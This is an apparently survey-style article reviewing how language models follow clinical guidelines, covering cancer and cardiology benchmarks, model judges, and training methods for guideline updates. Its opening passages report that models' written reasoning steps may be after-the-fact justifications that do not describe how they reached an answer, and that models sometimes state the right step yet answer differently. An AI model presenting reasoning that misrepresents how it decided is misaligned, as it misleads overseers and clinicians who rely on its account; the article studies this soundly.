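When a model has the whole case, the steps it lists are text it writes along with its answer, and they may not describe how it reached that answer. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-30B in July 2025, one of which reasons at length before replying. Both got 63.0% of the MEGA-CDP conclusions right, but the reasoning version had a pathway cost of 50.2%, compared with 34.3% for the other. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning version had already checked the criteria in its preliminary reasoning and then listed fewer of them in its answer.

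*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about cancer care, includes a case where a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation. A 16-year-old boy has Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, which has spread from his pelvis to his lungs. Doctors have treated him with chemotherapy, surgery and radiotherapy, and a scan shows that the lung tumours are gone. The guideline comes from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. Its pathway starts at metastatic disease and goes through treatment of the original tumour and further chemotherapy to the response in the lungs. If that response is complete, the next step is to consider irradiating both lungs.

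Without the tree, GPT-4.1 chose more chemotherapy and palliative surgery, and justified this with a fluent account of the harms of lung irradiation. With the tree in its prompt, it chose correctly and described each step of the pathway. Even this explanation names the chosen option before tracing a path to it, so it may be a justification written after the fact.

A model can also state the correct next step in its reasoning but give a different final answer. This happened in 3% to 9% of items in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on cancer decisions.

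The questions a model asks are better evidence of whether it follows a guideline than the steps it writes out, because the questions determine which facts it has. A model that never learned the sex of a hepatitis patient could apply the right ALT limit, which differs by sex, only by luck. However, a model can ask a question and disregard the answer.

### Reading the facts and applying the rules

A wrong decision can come from misreading the case or from misapplying the guideline. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, a study published in May 2026, measured these errors separately. Eleven models read 30 vignettes, picked out risk factors such as blood pressure, estimated each patient's ten-year risk with a standard European formula, and assigned a risk category. All of them extracted the risk factors almost perfectly, but their risk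 categories were much less reliable. GPT-4o agreed best with a panel of cardiologists, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

The researchers then ran the formula themselves on the facts the models had extracted. Agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model, so most of the errors came from the calculation, which ordinary software can do. Eight clinicians working individually reached 0.52. These figures are imprecise because they come from 30 vignettes, but doing the arithmetic separately consistently improved agreement.

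Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to whole decision trees. In their system, MedDEx, a language model reads the case and fills in a value for each condition. A conventional program then follows the tree, and the model writes up the result. They tested it on MEGA-CDP with two small models:

| Method | Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 83.2% | 74.3% |
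| Several copies of the model in discussion (MedAgents) | 77.2% | 67.3% |
| Model reads the case, program follows the tree | 96.3% | 92.2% |

The program could do this well only because the models had read most of the cases correctly. Many of the models' errors when working alone were therefore probably mistakes in applying the rules. With Qwen3-8B, the discussion method took 211 seconds per case and MedDEx took 15. The test favours the program because GPT-5.2 wrote the vignettes from the trees that the program follows. The figures are not comparable with the original MEGA-CDP results, where Qwen3-8B scored 60.9% on its own. Lu and colleagues probably gave the model the tree rather than the full guideline text, which would make the task easier.

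In another of their tests, which used 1,000 lung cancer cases, reading the case became the harder part. Even with MedDEx, the best of three small models identified the exact stage of the cancer in only 31.9% of cases. The program's performance also depended on the quality of the facts it received. It chose the same treatment scenario as the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases when given structured facts, but in only 24.7% when given a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the model.

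Telling a small model to reason step by step did not help it apply the guideline's rules. Given correct cancer stages and the guideline's entry rules, it chose the right lung cancer scenario 59.5% of the time without that instruction and 58.3% with it. The program reached 79.9% on the same inputs. Larger models may well benefit more from reasoning.

A program also cannot help if it starts in the wrong decision tree. Zhang and colleagues found that their nine models failed most consistently when they had to choose between guideline pathways before following one, such as whether a patient with liver cancer belongs on the pathway for surgery, a transplant or drug treatment. For 35.7% of the 1,586 items based on NCCN guidelines, none of the nine models answered correctly. This figure probably overstates the shared weakness, because more than half of the items involve choosing between treatments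 that the guideline permits, where the answer key may be too strict. MEGA-CDP doesn't test whether models can choose the right pathway, because it always supplies the right guideline.

### Why other tests give such different scores

MedGUIDE (May 2025) turned 55 NCCN decision trees covering 17 cancers into 7,747 multiple-choice questions, though some of the answers are now out of date. Language models wrote a patient vignette for each path through a tree, and the answer options are all the conclusions in that tree. GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models tested from memory, with 64.4% correct. Including the tree in the prompt raised its score to 77.5%, and raised the score of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 60.8% to 78.3%. Both models still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong with the tree in the prompt, so remembering the guideline was only part of the difficulty.

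Some questions are too easy. The one about the boy with Ewing sarcoma asks whether doctors should consider whole lung irradiation, which is almost word for word the correct option. The quality checks were also fairly weak. Li and colleagues trained a model to filter the questions using clinical ratings from one medical student and five people who worked or studied in biology and public health.

CancerGUIDE uses real records from 121 American patients with non-small-cell lung cancer. The records average about 55,000 characters each. Thirteen physicians, twelve of them board-certified oncologists, traced each patient's path through the NCCN decision tree, which took an average of 46.5 minutes per record. GPT-5 (August 2025) and o3 (April 2025) did best, naming the right final treatment in 36.4% of cases. GPT-5 scored 32.2% with minimal reasoning, 36.4% with medium and 33.9% with high, differences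 small enough to be due to chance.

The oncologists did not always agree either. In 11 cases, two oncologists read the same record, and they chose the same final treatment in seven (64%). One disagreement came from a mistake in staging the tumour, and two concerned whether the patient's care had followed the guideline. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%, so it is unclear how far the models were behind the oncologists.

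Three models took both cancer tests:

| Model | MedGUIDE, correct option | CancerGUIDE, correct final treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 64.4% | 29.8% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 60.8% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 60.1% | 35.5% |

The gap must come from the tests, since the models are the same. MedGUIDE's vignettes are short and contain the facts that decide the answer, and a model only has to recognise the right option. In CancerGUIDE, it has to find those facts in a long record, often work out the stage of the cancer, and produce the conclusion itself. The oncologists' records contained 48 different final recommendations. Part of the task is to describe the care a patient has already had, including care that broke the guideline, and the models were poor at telling whether care had broken it. The CancerGUIDE scores are probably closer to what a hospital would have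 seen from these models in 2025, though for only one type of cancer. The strongest models of December 2026 may do considerably better.

Results were more encouraging in a British study, Khattak and Townend's *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines* (2026), in which 17 models recommended drugs for 201 invented patients, based on 43 NICE guidelines. The study used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's suggested drugs that were right with the share of the right drugs that it suggested. If a patient needs three drugs and the model suggests four, two of them correct, its F1 is 57%. The best score rose from 32.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) to 45.7% for GPT-4 Turbo (2023) and 73.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024). All the most recent models did better when given the current recommendations.

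These results are compatible with the low CancerGUIDE scores. The British study measured progress over time on one set of invented cases and gave partial credit for an incomplete list of drugs, whereas CancerGUIDE gives no credit for a final treatment that is nearly right. The British study also didn't examine the steps behind a prescription, so a model could score well without following the guideline's pathway. Khattak and Townend credit advances in reasoning for the improvement, but o1-preview differed from the earlier models in other ways too. On MedGUIDE, OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 scored 62.4%, slightly below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

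Even the best models in the British study were less accurate for patients with several illnesses, and they occasionally suggested dangerous treatments. A decision tree for a single disease would not always prevent these suggestions.

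## Measuring adherence in conversations, and tests whose answers expire

The same model's adherence score can vary by tens of points depending on how the test is designed, such as whether it gives partial credit, as the British prescribing study did and CancerGUIDE did not. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug, a dose and a blood test after a month, and a model's reply leaves out the blood test. A multiple-choice question would usually count the answer as correct, because only one option names the right drug. A test that scores each part separately would give it 67%, and a test that requires the whole recommendation would give it 0%.

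Researchers also decide whether to supply the guideline, who writes the reference answer and who judges the replies. These are the choices behind four tests from earlier sections and CPGBench, the benchmark that Tan and colleagues built:

| Test | Format | Guideline supplied | Source of the reference answer | Judge | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE | Multiple choice | In one of two versions | NCCN's decision trees | None needed | No |
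| TempoMed-Bench | Multiple choice | No | A language model's extract from the guideline | None needed | No |
| ChronoEvo | Written recommendation | Yes, in the main results | GPT-5's extract from the guideline | GPT-5 | Separate scores for recognition and full incorporation |
| BMJ Best Practice test | Written plan | In some versions | Gemini 3 Flash's extract from BMJ's text | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Four levels, but only the top one counts |
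| CPGBench | Next reply in a conversation | No | GPT-4o's extract from the guideline | GPT-4o | No |

No two of these tests match in every column, so their scores are not directly comparable. MEGA-CDP also differs in that it scores the steps towards a conclusion as well as the conclusion.

### One conversation for each recommendation

Tan and colleagues published CPGBench in March 2026. They collected 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline libraries in nine countries and regions, and from two international organisations. GPT-4o picked out the genuine guidelines, and the researchers dropped everything from before 2015. That left 3,418 guidelines, from which GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations. Canada, Britain and Germany supplied 63% of them.

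For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives that advice to a patient. The researchers used each conversation in two tests. In the identification test, a model read the whole conversation and listed the guideline recommendations in it, along with the titles of the guidelines. In the adherence test, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model wrote the next reply without being told to follow a guideline. GPT-4o judged whether the list or the reply contained the recommendation.

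| Model | Identified | Named the guideline | Adhered | Adhered, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (2025) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
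| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (2024) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

The last column covers 6,632 recommendations that a language model classified as safety-critical, meaning that an omission, delay or mistake could cause severe harm or death within hours or days. Every model identified a larger share of these than of the full set, by 3 to 7 points, but adhered to a smaller share, by 1 to 5 points. One possible reason for the lower adherence is that the models were talking to patients. Emergency recommendations are often instructions for doctors, such as injecting adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, whereas the best reply to a patient may be to call an ambulance. The classifier was instructed to count unclear recommendations as safety-critical, so the set probably includes some that are not.

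Models named American, British and WHO guidelines most reliably. Four of the eight models never gave the right title for a guideline from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a much smaller body. GPT-5 named more titles than the DeepSeek and Qwen models for guidelines from most regions, but not for those from mainland China, where DeepSeek and Qwen were developed.

Adherence also varied by specialty. It was highest in preventive medicine and relatively high in paediatrics and family medicine, but no model reached 55% in radiology or thoracic surgery. This may reflect the format as much as the models' knowledge, since advice about vaccines or diet fits more naturally into a chat with a patient than advice about how to perform a scan.

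Fifty-six clinicians checked 1,500 of the conversations. They found nearly all at least partly suitable for both tests, but rated only 44% free of clinical faults. They found minor problems in most of the rest, such as a doctor who doesn't mention a treatment's risks or alternatives. All 56 were licensed in China and read the conversations in Chinese translation, so they could judge the medical logic better than whether the advice suited a clinic in Canada or Germany.

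### The gap between identifying advice and giving it

On average, the eight models identified 79.5% of recommendations and adhered to 42.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that models know guidelines much better than they apply them. That is probably true to some extent, but the comparison exaggerates the gap.

The identification test requires little medical knowledge, because the doctor's advice is already in the text and a careful reader with no training could list it. The judge looked only for the target recommendation, so a model was not penalized for listing every piece of advice. GPT-5 identified slightly fewer recommendations than the older GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may have lost some of this ability, but it may instead have scored lower because it wrote shorter lists. DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest, had the advantage of having written the conversations.

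The adherence test, by contrast, can fail a sensible reply. In one example from the judge's instructions, the guideline recommends that adults with Down syndrome have a diabetes test every three years from the age of 30. The reply tells a patient that the clinic wants new blood tests because last year's cholesterol was slightly high, and will then plan regular screening. It scores zero for not mentioning diabetes, although a doctor could reasonably have raised it a moment later.

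Other rules are lenient. If a guideline advises against a treatment, a reply can pass by not recommending it. A model asked about recovery after a stroke could get credit for following the advice against compression stockings without mentioning them.

The judge was also stricter about partial matches in one test than in the other. To check its verdicts, clinicians and postgraduate medical students rated 600 answers from each test as matching the recommendation fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o could only pass or fail them:

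| Test | Partial matches, according to people | Share of these that GPT-4o passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 41% | 80% |
| Adherence | 44% | 43% |

If GPT-4o had counted 80% of the partial matches in the adherence test as passes, the pass rate in this sample would have been about 16 points higher, which is more than two-fifths of the average 37-point gap. This estimate is rough because the partial matches in one test may have been closer to complete than those in the other. The published kappa scores for the judge, including 0.70 for adherence, exclude partial matches.

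Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all eight had the same conversations and were scored by the same judge. A fairer way to measure the gap itself would be to ask each model directly what the guideline recommends in that situation and score the answer by the same rules as the conversation. Repeating the conversation with the guideline in the prompt would then show how many failures came from not knowing the recommendation.

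### Agreement with guidelines newer than the model

To find out why GPT-4o's advice matched some guidelines published after its release, Tan and colleagues read 20 of its replies. They found four reasons:

- **The new edition repeated an old recommendation.** American guidance advised yearly flu vaccination for everyone from the age of six months in both its 2022 and 2024 editions.
- **The advice was already available elsewhere.** In 2025 NICE advised people planning a pregnancy after weight-loss surgery to ask their surgical unit about folic acid and other nutrients. A consensus paper had covered the subject in 2019.
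- **The recommendation required only ordinary tact.** One guideline suggests gently encouraging people who gamble to seek help if they are reluctant.
- **The judge was too lenient.** NICE recommended tebentafusp for a cancer of the eye. GPT-4o mentioned only that immunotherapy might be an option, and the judge accepted this because tebentafusp is a type of immunotherapy.

None of these requires knowledge of the new guideline. To test whether a model is up to date, researchers need recommendations that have changed and that the model could not work out from general medical knowledge.

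CPGBench uses guidelines dating back to 2015. The researchers excluded documents marked as archived, but kept those with no stated status. Some of the 32,155 reference answers have therefore probably been superseded, and a model that gave current advice on those topics would be marked wrong.

### When the answer key goes out of date

MedGUIDE, from May 2025, shows how quickly a test's answers can expire. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts compare MedGUIDE's liver and lung cancer questions with the latest NCCN versions. The answers still matched for 92.2% of the liver questions but only 43.8% of the lung questions. NCCN updates its liver guideline one to three times a year and its lung guideline four to six times.

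An outdated key can make an improvement look like a decline. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on current NCCN recommendations and tested it before and after. For comparison they used SEER-Bench, their own set of 1,992 cases from an American cancer registry, in which a model has to work out the stage of the cancer under current rules:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
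| MedGUIDE, liver (mostly current) | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| MedGUIDE, lung (mostly outdated) | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| SEER-Bench, lung (current) | 44.8% | 58.4% |

These figures are for the most successful training format. The lung score on MedGUIDE also fell with each of the seven other updating methods tested. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that the updates had made the model worse.

The two lung tests measure different things, though, since MedGUIDE asks mostly about treatment and SEER-Bench about staging. Two larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both from early 2026, scored 85.1% and 82.1% on the MedGUIDE lung questions. If only 43.8% of the test's answers are current, both models must have chosen the outdated answer to at least two-thirds of the other questions. They may have relied on old guidance. But MedGUIDE takes its options from the old decision trees, so the current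 answer may not have been available, and the outdated one may have been the best choice left. In that case, an up-to-date model would not necessarily lose marks.

Other fields also change quickly. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared BMJ Best Practice in December 2025 and September 2026. BMJ had revised 283 of the American edition's topics between those dates, and the clinical advice had changed substantively in 140 of them, about 40% of the 354 topics studied. Most recommendations within those 140 topics presumably stayed the same, but identifying them would require checking.

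A test meant to last therefore needs dates in both its questions and its answers. Each question should state when and where the consultation takes place, and each answer should record the edition and exact passage it is based on. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* does this for every criterion that makes a medical claim. Its evidence comes from a controlled collection of about 40,000 documents, with current evidence-based guidelines and official safety notices in the top tier.

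With such records, the maintainers can find the questions that a revision affects, recheck them and release a new version of the test. If they also keep the superseded answers with their dates, they can count outdated advice separately from other mistakes. Questions on unchanged advice, like most of MedGUIDE's liver questions, are also useful because they show whether updating the model made it worse at questions it used to answer correctly. Anyone publishing a score should give the test version and the model's date.

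Bergamaschi and colleagues cannot release their vignettes because BMJ owns the copyright to the underlying text, and Tan and colleagues have not released their data because most guideline publishers restrict redistribution. Outsiders therefore cannot check either answer key.

### GAPS: generating the test from the guideline

Rewriting a test by hand after every revision would be slow. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, automated the work for lung cancer. They started from version 3.2025 of NCCN's guideline and added the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one further round of citations. Language models then used this fixed collection to write 92 questions at four levels:

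| Level | Questions | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact or recommendation | 39 | 0.72 |
| Explain the reasons or evidence | 29 | 0.70 |
| Decide for a patient whom the guideline covers | 17 | 0.68 |
| Decide for a patient whom it covers only partly | 7 | 0.45 |

For each question, an automated system searched the collection, noted how certain the evidence was, and wrote the scoring criteria. On average there are about 12 points that an answer should contain, graded as essential, important or optional, and about seven errors that it should avoid. Three language models decide by majority vote which criteria apply to an answer. The score is then:

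score = (weight of the points included − penalties for errors) ÷ total weight of all the points

The result is limited to between 0 and 1, and a single critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, reduces it to 0. A partly complete answer can therefore earn some credit, but extra detail cannot offset dangerous advice.

The other models' scores fell further than GPT-5's when they had to apply the guideline. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 0.42 at the third level, and every model except GPT-5 scored below 0.35 at the fourth. Claude Opus 4 also made 25% of the possible critical errors at the fourth level, but that was only four errors, because the seven questions had about 16 such criteria in total.

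Chen and colleagues also altered the questions. Adding irrelevant details barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, whose third-level score fell from 0.62 to 0.60. Adding a false premise, such as a statement that the patient has already started an unsuitable drug, lowered the score to 0.33. This matters when guidelines change because a doctor who has missed a revision may ask a question based on the old advice.

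Five senior clinicians agreed with the automated judges on 90% of the scoring decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. This shows that the judges applied the criteria well, but the criteria themselves could still be wrong. They are least certain at the fourth level, where the guideline has no direct recommendation and a language model extrapolated the reference answer from related evidence. A question at this level might ask how to manage a lung nodule during pregnancy. The published questions are also based on version 3.2025 of the guideline, so they will expire like MedGUIDE's unless somebody runs the process again.

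### HealthBench: criteria written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, instead relies on physicians, who wrote the criteria for judging replies to each of its 5,000 health conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that every criterion carries positive or negative points, so a reply can gain points for recommending urgent care and lose them for a false statement. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, has 525 conversations started by medical professionals.

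OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation among the qualities the two tests assess. Adherence to guidelines is not on the list, but much of the grading depends on it. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional. They traced about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions directly to a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document.

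Kaul and Khurshid see this as a weakness. Large studies have found that doctors' care matches guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, so physicians who write test criteria may be deferring to the guidelines rather than drawing on their own experience. Another explanation is that doctors don't always deliver the care they know is right, in which case the criteria are better than the practice. Either way, a model needs to agree with guidelines fairly often to score well on clinical points.

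Chen and colleagues criticise HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence. Kaul and Khurshid's audit suggests that a link usually exists but that someone has to reconstruct it. Without a record of the guideline edition behind each criterion, maintainers cannot easily find the criteria that a revision has made obsolete. GAPS has those records, but its lung cancer questions, written by a language model, are a weak test of how well a model handles the varied requests that doctors make.

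The published HealthBench Professional scores cover models from early 2026, which are well behind the strongest models of December. *MDIA* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's results, and Huang and colleagues ran the test themselves:

| System | OpenAI's result | Huang and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 0.590 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.481 | 0.538 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.470 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.503 |
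| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.438 | 0.509 |
| Physicians' written answers | 0.437 | – |

The developers of MDIA, a system in which several AI agents work together, report a higher score of 0.627. The two results for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by 0.071, more than the difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini in either column. Small leads on this test therefore mean little unless the same team ran both models in the same way.

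These totals also don't show how well a model uses guidelines, because they combine clinical content with other qualities. Attempts to add guideline knowledge have had mixed effects. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a score of 0.68 on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations for a system that searches medical sources, compared with 0.40 to 0.46 for GPT-5, though the system's developers ran the test. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B retrieved text, its score on HealthBench Professional fell from 0.247 to 0.177.

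*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes VerClin, a system that checks a model's reasoning against guideline rules. It did best on care consultations, documentation and deliberately difficult requests, but did worse than ordinary retrieval on medical research and on requests made in good faith. Scoring the guideline-based criteria separately, and recording the guideline edition used for each, would be more informative than the total score.

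### How far to trust a model judge

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench and reported that it agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked more closely at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors:

| Clinicians' verdicts | GPT-4.1 found no error | GPT-4.1 found an error |
|---|---|---|
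| Both found no error | 3,175 | 221 |
| They disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both found an error | 246 | 205 |

When both clinicians found an error, GPT-4.1 missed it in 246 of 451 cases, or 55%. Its overall agreement with the clinicians looks respectable because all three rated most of the answers accurate. The clinicians also disagreed with each other in a quarter of the cases, so there was often no agreed verdict to compare with GPT-4.1's. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that GPT-4.1 could have been right anywhere from 66% to 100% of the time, depending on who was correct when the verdicts differed.

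Newer judges may be better at finding errors, but the usual checks would not necessarily show this improvement. In the BMJ Best Practice study, for example, physicians had rated only one of the 200 plans used to check the judge as a major deviation. Bergamaschi and colleagues therefore call for further checks on sets with more severe errors. For guidelines, such a set should include fluent, well-organised answers that follow a superseded edition, since a judge trained on that edition may well accept them.

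## Training models on guidelines and their updates

Developers can also train a guideline's content into the model, so that nobody has to supply the text with each question. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | What goes in | What changes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training on text | Guideline documents | The model gets better at predicting that text | The ability to answer questions |
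| Fine-tuning on questions | Questions paired with good answers | The model's answers to those questions and, ideally, to similar ones | Answers on other subjects |
| Editing stored facts | One new fact at a time | A few chosen parts of the model, or a small add-on | General ability, if the edits spread |
| Rewarding reasoning steps | Questions and a checker that scores the model's attempts | The kinds of reasoning the model tends to produce | Sound reasoning, if the checker is unreliable |

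### Training on the text alone

The simplest method is to continue pretraining on the guidelines themselves. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this as a comparison for their own method, training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce passages from American guidelines. The model's average score on four medical tests fell from 53.3% to 48.5%. Its score on MedQA, a set of American licensing exam questions, fell from 73.2% to 65.0%.

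One likely reason is that Alibaba had already trained the model to answer questions, and training it to reproduce documents weakened that skill. The collection was also small, at 841 documents. Developers may avoid the damage by mixing guidelines into a much larger and more varied body of text.

### Learning a fact without applying it

Fine-tuning on questions is closer to what the model will have to do. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early test in *FineTuneBench*, using OpenAI's and Google's paid fine-tuning services. They collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and trained each model on 50 that it did not already follow. They then asked the training questions again, along with questions about vignettes that depended on the same facts.

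| Model | Training question | Vignette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 60% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (September 2024) | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 16% | 16% |

One guideline update raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 in adults without other illnesses. The fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 75 when asked for the threshold, but it recommended the vaccine for a healthy 72-year-old woman on the grounds that she was over 60.

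These models are now old, and the researchers mostly kept the services' default settings. Some vignettes also had yes-or-no answers, so a few correct replies may have been guesses. The gap between the two columns is still a useful warning, because a developer who checked only the training questions would have thought GPT-4o mini had learned nearly everything.

### The same updates in four formats

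The way developers write training questions affects how well a model can use what it learns. Huang and colleagues, from the healthcare company of the Chinese technology firm iFlytek and a joint university laboratory, tested this in August 2026.

They took current recommendations from NCCN's cancer guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B (July 2025) whether each was correct. Whenever the model rejected one, they asked what it would recommend instead and how the two differed. The "old" advice in their training data is therefore whatever the model preferred, and some of it may never have appeared in a guideline. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote the same updates in four formats:

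- **Short answer:** the model reads about one patient, recommends care and explains why.
- **Fill in the blank:** the model supplies a missing drug, threshold or decision.
- **Multiple select:** the model picks every correct option for one patient.
- **Extended matching:** the model matches several related patients to answers from one shared list.

A change in lung cancer staging shows how extended matching works. Until the end of 2024, the rules did not distinguish between cancer in one group of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest and cancer in several groups. Since January 2025 they have. An invented question might offer stages IB, IIB, IIIA and IIIB as the shared list for three patients, each with a 3.5 cm tumour and no distant spread:

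| Lymph nodes with cancer | Stage until 2024 | Stage from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | IB | IB |
| One group in the middle of the chest, on the tumour's side | IIIA | IIIA |
| Several groups there | IIIA | IIIB |

A model that learned only that "IIIA is now IIIB" would stage the second patient incorrectly. Training on both patients together forces it to learn which detail changes the stage. Surgery is often still an option at stage IIIA, while stage IIIB is usually treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

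The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each format, using 2,530 questions each time. They used LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. They tested each copy on SEER-Bench, their set of cancer-staging cases. Each case leaves out one part of the staging, which the model must infer. They also tested each copy on HealthBench Professional to see whether the training had harmed broader clinical ability.

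| Version of Qwen3-4B | SEER-Bench, correct answer | SEER-Bench, correct answer and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
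| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

All four formats improved staging, extended matching the most, with no sign of harm on HealthBench Professional. Part of extended matching's lead may come from repetition, because each of its questions contained 2.7 patients on average, while questions in the other formats contained only one. Huang and colleagues therefore enlarged the other three sets to include as many patient cases. Short answers then reached 63.4%, 1.4 points behind extended matching. The original lead of 2.1 points had a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.9, so a lead of 1.4 could easily be due to chance.

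Matching's advantage in reasoning is more convincing. Even after the enlargement, both the answer and the reasoning were right in 56.2% of cases with the best of the other formats, compared with 59.6% with matching. When each matching question grouped unrelated patients, accuracy fell to 62.5%, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from comparing similar cases.

It is less clear whether the model learned to replace old rules. The researchers counted only about 50 SEER-Bench cases (2.5%) that would have a different answer under an earlier staging rule. Extended matching raised accuracy on these cases from 56% to 62%, a difference of three patients. Most of the seven-point gain therefore came from cases where the old and new rules give the same stage.

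The study also leaves open whether the format would help the largest models. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the gain did not shrink as the models got larger. The largest version rose from 58.7% to 67.8%, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026), which scored 67.3% without extra training. But they did not train any of the much larger models that lead the field. Such a model would probably reject fewer of the current recommendations before training, which would leave less to teach it. Staging is also a narrow skill, and on HealthBench Professional the matching version of Qwen3-4B scored about half as high as Claude Opus 4.6.

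### Editing stored facts

Editing is meant to change one fact and leave everything else alone. AlphaEdit alters the parameters in a few of the model's layers (five of 36 here) and calculates the change to disturb other knowledge as little as possible. RECIPE keeps the original parameters and trains an add-on that turns each new fact into a few artificial words, which the software places in front of relevant questions.

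Neither method preserved the model's other abilities in Huang and colleagues' experiment. HealthBench Professional scores fell by 60% with RECIPE and 65% with AlphaEdit, and the losses were similar when the researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaEdit also barely improved staging. RECIPE improved staging accuracy more than three of the four question formats did, but the model's reasoning got worse, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Only 77% of its correct answers came with correct reasoning, compared with 88% for the original model and 92% after extended matching.

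Guideline recommendations may be a poor fit for these methods, which researchers developed largely on short facts such as who holds an office. A recommendation ties an action to a group of patients and a set of conditions, and other recommendations often depend on it. However, Huang and colleagues report only one configuration of each method, on small models, and fewer or gentler edits might do less harm.

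### MedGuideX: questions generated from executable rules

For their main experiment, Shen and colleagues instead turned recommendations into short computer programs and used these to produce training questions with known answers. Language models extracted 3,796 usable recommendations from the 841 American documents and converted each into a decision tree. After automatic checks, 2,793 became working programs.

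To make a factual question, the software picks values for a patient's age, test results and so on, then runs the program to get the answer. A counterfactual question is about how the answer would change if one fact were different. Shen and colleagues used American guidelines, but WHO's hepatitis B rule can serve as an example. Suppose a 36-year-old woman has an ALT of 25 and the rule recommends treating her, but her viral DNA level is hidden. The counterfactual question is what the rule would recommend if she were a man.

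1. **Infer the hidden fact.** The rule requires more than 2,000 units of viral DNA, so the hidden level must be above that.
2. **Change one fact.** The patient is now male, and everything else stays the same.
3. **Apply the rule again.** The ALT limit is now 30 instead of 19. An ALT of 25 is below it, so the rule no longer recommends treatment.

Such questions should discourage a model from memorising that "hepatitis B with 3,000 units means treatment". But the researchers kept only the counterfactual questions in which the changed fact also changed the correct decision. A model could therefore learn that any change to a patient matters, when doctors often have to recognise that a change does not affect the decision.

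Training had two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 10,000 questions of both kinds, with worked explanations. They then used reinforcement learning on the factual questions, rewarding the model when its answer matched the program's. This produced MedGuideX-9B:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | With retrieved guidelines | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning (published case reports) | 32.7% | 31.9% | 41.4% |
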